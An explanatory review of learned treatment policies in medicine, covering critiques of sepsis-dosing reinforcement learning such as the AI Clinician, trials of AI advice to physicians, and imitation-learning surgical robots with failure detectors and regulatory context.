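*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) gives a more readable description of doctors' decisions than the ECMO study. It uses decision trees to model how doctors treat rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease, in 1,565 patients with eight treatment options. An ordinary tree split mainly on the previous treatment, because patients usually stay on the same drug, and then repeated many of the same rules in each branch. The researchers replaced it with one tree that predicts whether the patient will switch drugs and another, trained only on switches, that predicts the new drug. If the chance of a switch is 20% and 60% of similar patients who switch get drug B, the model gives drug B a probability of 12%. A doctor can follow each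 branch and object to a rule that makes no sense.

A system that flags departures from standard care doesn't have to learn the standard from records. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a randomized trial of a language model that told physicians how their care compared with SEP-1, a written protocol for treating sepsis. The trial covered 66 physicians and 301 patients and was designed to test whether the feedback improved compliance with the protocol. Compliance is a reasonable measure of whether a reminder works, but following the protocol benefits a patient only if the protocol is right for that patient.

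Matsson and colleagues also use their description to recommend a policy of giving each patient the treatment that doctors most often choose for similar patients. They allow any of the $k$ most common treatments if the data are too sparse to evaluate that policy. Suppose doctors choose among four drugs with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and a treatment involves ten such decisions. Among 1,000 recorded patients, about one would have received the most common drug every time, while about 107 would always have received one of the two most common. The broader policy is therefore much easier to evaluate, but it leaves more of the choice to the doctor.

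Matsson and colleagues estimated that such policies would do better on average than current practice in arthritis and in sepsis. The estimates for policies trained by reinforcement learning varied too much to be useful. The researchers do not guarantee an improvement, and hidden confounders could bias their estimates.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to go beyond clinicians' habits concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors give fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to keep blood pressure up, but the best doses for an individual patient are unknown. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to recommend doses. Their method is offline reinforcement learning, rather than imitation or inverse reinforcement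 learning, because they chose the reward themselves.

They built it in these steps:

1. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012.
2. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patient states.
3. They divided the doses of each drug type into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
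4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. They gave a reward of 100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

The researchers repeated this with 500 different groupings of the patients and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid on average than the clinicians gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

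The claimed benefit is suspiciously large. On a scale from −100 to 100, a score of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of at most about 8%, while 16.4% of these patients died in the hospital. For the claim to be true, better doses of two types of drug would have to prevent about half of these deaths, in a disease for which, according to the paper, recent attempts to develop new treatments have been uniformly unsuccessful.

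The link between survival and receiving the policy's recommended dose is also weak evidence. The policy recommends the middle dose of each level, so a patient on an extreme dose is always far from the recommendation. Doctors give extreme doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die under any policy.

### Why giving no drugs scored so well

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the original paper. In most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases, because it gave almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently.

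They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with a vasopressor within one block. The average pressure then looks normal even though the patient received the drug, so a policy could learn to give it to patients who don't need it. In their re-creation with one-hour blocks, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

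*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) is the developers' reply. They objected, with good reason, that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and that one patient's case proves little. They agreed that four-hour intervals are coarse, and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

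The developers replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy used only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. This explains the odd score, but it also confirms that the method can end up comparing patients who were not equally ill. The developers argued that their own policy did not benefit from this because it gave more vasopressors than the clinicians did. That shows the policy was not simply avoiding treatment, but the patients who counted most in its estimate may still have been less ill than the rest.

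The group then moved toward live use. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues assessed the system against four defined clinical hazards. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a shadow study in two British hospital trusts. A follow-up, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units and prepare for a large randomized trial. Its registry entry dates from February 2023 and lists its status as unknown.

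A conventional trial can at least test the general direction of the policy's advice. The protocol *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* randomly assigns patients to receive either restricted fluids with early vasopressors, or more fluid first with vasopressors later if needed. Even a clear result would not show whether the AI Clinician picks the right dose for each patient.

### Staying close to clinicians

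A learner that maximizes estimated survival will favor treatments that did well by chance in the records. Suppose standard care saves 80% of patients in a certain state, while ten rarely used alternatives each save 70%, and the records contain five patients for each alternative. The chance that all five patients survived is 17% for any one alternative, and the chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is 84%. The learner will probably choose a worse treatment because it appears to save everyone. The AI Clinician's cutoff of five observations is too low to rule this out.

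Many methods therefore keep the policy close to what clinicians did. One common form is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated chance of survival after treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy stays with the clinicians. A treatment that clinicians never give gets a probability of zero, however good its estimate.

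In an invented example, clinicians give treatment A to 90% of patients and B to 10%. A saves 70% of patients, and the estimate for B is 80%:

| Policy | Share given B | Survival if B saves 80% | Survival if B really saves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 10% | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| Strong constraint ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 23% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Weaker constraint ($\lambda = 0.05$) | 45% | 74.5% | 65.5% |
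| Highest estimate only | 100% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

Constraining the policy to stay close to what clinicians did limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but it also prevents most of the gain if the estimate is right. If clinicians share a bad habit, the constraint keeps the policy close to that habit.

It also keeps the policy close enough to the records for researchers to evaluate it. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* describes a policy for dosing a sedative that differed so much from the clinicians' dosing that the effective sample size was 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. The researchers acknowledge that these samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

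Methods differ in where they apply the constraint. The AI Clinician restricted the actions it could recommend. Clinicians had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time in only 513 of its 750 states. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that the data support poorly. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies the constraint when the policy makes a recommendation instead of during training. The policy's estimated value on MIMIC-III patients was higher than the clinicians', but it was not used to treat those patients.

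Some researchers also judge a policy by its agreement with clinicians, as in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), although a policy can improve care only where it disagrees with them.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning model on records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to recommend when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. According to Lesnick's summary of the study, the model recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that this result does not show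 that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do. The study was retrospective, so patients who got vasopressin early may have differed in ways their charts did not record.

### A trial with insulin

Evidence from patients who received the advice is stronger for insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomized trial with 149 adults who had type 2 diabetes. A machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for one group, and senior specialists set them for the other. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, patients in the AI group had blood sugar in the target range 76.4% of the time over five days in the hospital, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran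 from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 better, so the system was not meaningfully worse, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Insulin dosing is a favorable case because blood sugar responds within hours, a sensor can measure it continuously, and doctors agree on a target range. In sepsis, the outcome that matters may come weeks later, and improving a short-term measurement such as blood pressure does not always improve survival. A five-day trial of insulin dosing therefore provides little support for a policy that doses vasopressors.

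### Following bad advice

Most proposals leave the final decision to a physician, who has to notice when the policy is wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin. Each physician saw six sepsis cases. The researchers had made up the AI's advice, and in two cases it was dangerous, with doses that were much too high or too low.

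Physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% if asking a senior colleague counts, and 29% of the safe ones. If 1% of a real system's recommendations were dangerous and physicians reacted the same way, they would stop about 295 out of every 1,000. Only eight of those would be dangerous, and about two other dangerous recommendations would get through.

Performance in real care could be worse. The participants may have been more wary than usual because they knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and a third of the advice was extreme. A physician who has seen months of good advice may pay less attention, like a driver whose automated car rarely makes a mistake. Explanations may not help much, since the physicians looked more often at dangerous advice than at safe advice but did not look more often at the explanations that came with it.

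Physicians can also improve on poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need help. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the advice would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice were right 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. These figures don't show how well the physicians would have done without advice.

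### When practice changes

A policy also goes out of date. The records in MIMIC-III end in 2012, and the current definition of sepsis dates from 2016, yet researchers were still evaluating new sepsis policies on MIMIC-III in November 2026. A policy cloned from those records would reproduce the care a Boston hospital gave more than a decade ago.

Moving a model to new hospitals can also expose weaknesses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic. Independent researchers found that it detected only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Good predictions do not guarantee good results. According to Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, an alert for kidney injury that had done well on old records made outcomes worse when hospitals used it. A policy that recommends doses can do harm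 in more ways than these two systems, which only issue warnings.

Once clinicians follow a policy, its advice affects the records used to train the next version. Suppose doctors choose drug A for 60% of similar patients and drug B for 40%, and a policy recommends A because it is more common. If doctors follow the advice half the time and otherwise choose as before, A's share rises to 80%. If their own habits then shift to match and developers retrain the policy, A's share rises to 90%, and to 95% after another round. Doctors now agree with the policy more often, but there is no new evidence that A is better, and fewer patients receive B, which makes it harder to find out whether B is better. Hospitals can limit this problem by recording when a doctor saw the advice and by continuing to treat some patients without it.

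Clinicians' expectations can have a similar effect even without a policy. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI Clinician's lead developer, warns that past decisions shape recorded outcomes. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients they believe are dying, those patients die, and the record appears to confirm the doctors' belief. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients, but had to identify them from when they last received a vasopressor and when they died.

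### Rules for decision-support software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must give recommendations to a health professional, must not analyze medical images or signals from monitoring equipment, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A readable decision tree is more likely to meet the last condition than a neural network that outputs only a dose. The exemption does not require evidence that patients do better.

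The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is stricter. Software that informs treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires review by an independent body. If a decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a vasopressor dose can, the software is in class III, the highest-risk class. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that do not yet apply to medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must help users stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs influence its later training.

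## How far have robots that copy surgeons come?

A surgical robot has to choose its next movement several times a second, whereas a clinician on a ward may adjust a dose every few hours, so small copying errors have more chances to add up in surgery. In other respects, surgery suits imitation learning much better than prescribing does. Sensors can record each movement directly, so researchers don't have to guess the action from a change in the patient. They can also let a policy practice in closed-loop tests on silicone models, removed organs and dead animals, where mistakes harm no one, long before it touches a patient.

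### SRT-H

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally steers from a console, to do part of a gallbladder removal on its own. This part involves clipping and cutting two tubes, usually the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. In 17 steps, the robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after every clip and cut.

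The system has two policies. The first, a planner, takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inserted into the body, every three seconds. It outputs the next step of the operation, aყes-or-no flag, and a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The flag determines whether the second policy receives the step or the correction. The second policy turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy predicts again.

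*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind the system, about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders. The data include 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and about 5,155 recoveries, which make up 28% of the total. In a recovery, the person at the console deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, as if a grasp had missed, and then showed how to continue. To get hundreds of demonstrations from one organ, the team used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, except in the last repetition. The experts were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project website, the team also refined the planner with a form of DAgger in which the corrections are instructions in words.

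The robot completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not trained on. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not steer it. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70%. A wrong correction probably did little harm because the planner could issue a new one three seconds later. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

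Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%. The result is still impressive for a 17-step task. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would complete the whole task only 84% of the time.

### What a living body adds

The gallbladders had no blood flow and did not move with breathing. In the recordings, a third robot arm held each one still, and someone had already separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue. The team left out about 10% of the organs because the artery branched or crossed the duct, but surgeons have to treat patients with this anatomy too.

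Breathing would move the target while the robot carries out an earlier plan. SRT-H clips and cuts in chunks of about 20 actions. A chunk takes two-thirds of a second if the robot acts at the recordings' sampling rate. If the tissue moves back and forth by 10 millimeters during a five-second breath, it can shift by about 4 millimeters during one chunk. Shorter chunks would reduce this error but lose the benefits of action chunking.

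Bleeding hides the tissue and changes its appearance. The team used red dye to test the effect of the changed appearance, and the robot still performed well. But a bleeding artery, unlike dye, keeps flowing and limits how long the robot can spend on corrections.

SRT-H's corrections handle mistakes after which the robot can try again, such as a missed grasp or a clip applier that overshoots, but no instruction can undo a cut through the wrong duct. In DAgger's guarantee, the loss from a single mistake is $\mu$, which is small for most of the operation and very large when the scissors close.

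### Recording a surgeon's own hands

Surgeons do most keyhole operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. Yee, Oh and colleagues built a small logger that clips onto such an instrument (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). Its three sensors measure the instrument's angle, its depth in the body, and how far its jaws are open. They trained a diffusion policy on these recordings that controls two robot arms as they remove a rabbit's appendix.

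The policy receives the endoscope image and each instrument's angle and depth, but not the position of the jaws. When it also received the jaw position, it learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed, another example of the copycat problem.

In the first version of the logger, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than angle readings, a delay of more than three decisions. A policy trained without correcting this delay succeeded at lifting the appendix in simulation 19% of the time, compared with 81% for a policy trained with the correction. Yet the uncorrected policy had the lower open-loop error, 0.138 compared with 0.148.

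### A test of 31 designs

The researchers chose the policy's design by testing 31 candidates in a simulator. They had trained the candidates on 533 demonstrations, totaling 74 minutes, from two rabbit cadavers, and had built the simulator from depth images of similar scenes. Each candidate got 16 attempts of 15 seconds. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue without a safety violation. A violation occurred if an instrument's shaft moved more than 10 millimeters from the point where it enters the body, which happens when the robot pushes too hard.

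The best design used a large image network that other researchers had already trained on general images. The team compared versions that left this network unchanged with versions that trained its last few blocks of layers on the surgical data:

| Blocks trained | Open-loop action error | Safety violations | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
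| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

An open-loop test would have ranked the last version best, even though it had the most violations. The simulator could account for part of this reversal. The policies learned from real images, and training more of the network may have made them more sensitive to the difference between real and simulated tissue. That sensitivity would still be a weakness, since the view in a new patient also differs from the training images.

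The 81% success rate also comes from only 16 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 93%, and the top score among 31 candidates is usually partly due to chance. But the difference between violation rates of 6% and 69% is much too large for chance to explain.

The winning design carried out three actions before predicting again. When it predicted again after every action, violations rose from 19% to 69% and successes fell from 81% to 31%. The study does not establish why. One possible reason is the policy's short memory, which covers only 0.2 seconds. Zeng and colleagues found with other robots that a policy with little memory gains more from carrying out several actions per prediction. On a real cadaver, the winning design ran for about 18 minutes without a violation.

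### Four live rabbits

For operations on live animals, the team trained the same design from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals. The surgeon cut each appendix with electric current only once, in the last demonstration on that animal, so the data contains at most four real cuts.

The policy then operated on four other rabbits in one day. In each case, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The robot completed three of the four operations, from the first grasp to the cut, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, one arm started with its joints in an awkward position, and the controller stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later, with no visible abnormalities.

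The researchers call this shared autonomy because the surgeon also pressed a key to indicate which phase the operation was in. The policy has only 0.2 seconds of memory, too little to identify the phase on its own. A separate network was meant to recognize the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on 24.6% of steps, about the same as random guessing among the four phases. The researchers attribute this to the endoscope used in the live operations, whose images differed from those in training. SRT-H's planner was far more accurate at a similar task, but it was tested under much the same conditions as those in its training data.

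Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The failed attempt was due to a problem with the handover rather than the policy, but both would have to work when treating a patient.

The study also raises some doubt about how much training on dead tissue can help. Starting from the policy trained on cadavers clearly lowered the open-loop error when the team used a quarter of the live recordings, but barely lowered it when they used half or more. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. They may be right, but this comparison relies on tests with recordings, and such tests had ranked the simulated designs in the wrong order.

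### Holding the thread

A robot can also copy the surgeon's assistant, whose mistakes usually do less harm. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to grab the loose end of a thread after each stitch and pull it tight. They recorded 160 demonstrations on a silicone skin pad, totaling less than an hour of movement.

Four types of policy, each tested in 20 trials, grasped the thread 50% to 75% of the time. The most common failure was a depth error, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. This happened in 20% to 35% of trials. More demonstrations did not eliminate these errors, probably because two ordinary webcams give too little information about the distance to a thin thread. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% of trials.

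The researchers also removed the blue surgical drape that had covered the background in every demonstration, a much smaller change than the variation among operating rooms. The best policy's success rate fell from 75% to 50%, and two others dropped to 10%.

In a live trial, the best policy assisted a surgeon stitching a silicone pad and handled 23 of 25 stitches (92%). The policy itself had not improved since the benchmark, but the surgeon could turn near misses into successes by nudging the thread a few millimeters toward the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. In both failures, the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct the robot. If each stitch independently had a 92% chance of success, 19% of 20-stitch wounds would be closed without such an interruption.

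### Noticing a failure in time

A surgeon watching a robot may react too late, so researchers are developing programs that monitor a policy as it acts. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model called FoMo-FD on successful demonstrations only. It uses four recent images and the robot's next four commands to learn what the camera should show afterward. It gives a high score to an image that doesn't fit, such as one where the needle is still on the tissue after the robot has closed its gripper and lifted.

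The researchers recorded 19 successful runs of the policy on each task and set the alarm threshold at the highest score from those runs. If the next successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most one in 20.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents a method that is meant to predict failures in robots that pick up objects from a table. It scores each moment by whether the object is in view, looks like the training images and is in a good position to grasp. A second network then predicts the lowest score the robot will reach during the rest of the task. If the prediction is below zero, the program adjusts the robot's next action in small steps until the prediction is positive again. It halts the robot if ten adjustments are not enough.

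| | FoMo-FD | TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Simulated surgical tasks and a da Vinci robot with synthetic tissue | Picking up candy and moving objects |
| Failures caught | 95.6% of failed runs | 99.2% of unsafe moments |
| Average timing | 0.98 seconds after the failure begins | 0.41 seconds before the failure |
| False alarms | 2.5% of successful runs | 1.6% of safe moments |
| Response | Alarm only | Corrects the action or halts |

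The false-alarm rates are not comparable, because one is per moment and FoMo-FD's is per run of a short task. At 20 decisions a second, an alarm in 1.6% of safe moments would mean one about every three seconds, which is tolerable only because the usual response is a slight correction. In an operation with 17 short tasks, FoMo-FD would have about a 35% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and a surgeon who gets false alarms that often may start to ignore the system's alarms.

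A one-second delay is also long in surgery. At 50 millimeters per second, the speed limit of the arms in the rabbit study, an instrument could travel almost 5 centimeters before the alarm. FoMo-FD's results depend on a camera mounted on the instrument. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, it detected only 46% of failures. With the instrument camera, it detected 99% of the failures the researchers had staged, but 88% of those the policy made by itself.

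A real robot arm using TAIL-Safe succeeded in every trial in which objects were out of place, compared with 20% to 25% of trials without it. But TAIL-Safe's safety network needs examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a simulated copy of the table. The objects were rigid and stayed within 5 centimeters of their usual positions. Soft tissue that tears and bleeds is much harder to simulate.

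### Stopping inside a patient

A robot that stops with its jaws around an appendix may still cause harm, because the patient's breathing pulls the tissue against the grip. Opening the jaws could release a vessel they were holding shut, and withdrawing the instrument could tear the tissue it holds. Turning off the cutting current is almost always right. After that, the best general response is probably to hold still with limited force and hand over to a surgeon. The surgeon must already be at the controls and know what the robot was doing, so one surgeon could not easily supervise several operations at once.

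Stopping is much safer before a clip or a cut than during one, so the strictest checks should come beforehand. The rabbit robot could turn on the current only if the policy's signal to do so was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator allowed it. A separate limit would have stopped the arms if a shaft had strayed 5 millimeters from its entry point, but no shaft strayed more than 0.84 millimeters under the policy's control.

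### Autonomy and approval

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains that researchers often rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale modeled on the one for cars. The scale runs from level 0, where the surgeon does everything, to level 5, where the robot does. Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of operations in the United States involved a robot in 2025, and that a surgeon controlled its every movement.

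SRT-H and the rabbit robot roughly fit level 2, at which a robot performs a task that a surgeon chooses and supervises. Some other demonstrations involve less autonomy than they seem to. Surgeons remotely controlled a humanoid robot that removed a pig's gallbladder in July 2026, according to *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Authorizing a robot for a surgeon to steer does not show that a learned policy can steer it safely.

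The FDA is still working out how to judge such policies. It issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), and its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include further guidance on AI and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a two-day workshop, which opened on December 2, on weighing the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or under remote control.

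Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to address questions about animal testing and simulation in its draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answers will matter for learned policies. The rabbit team used simulation to identify unsafe designs that the recordings had not revealed, but only tests in live animals could show whether the chosen design worked in the presence of breathing and bleeding.
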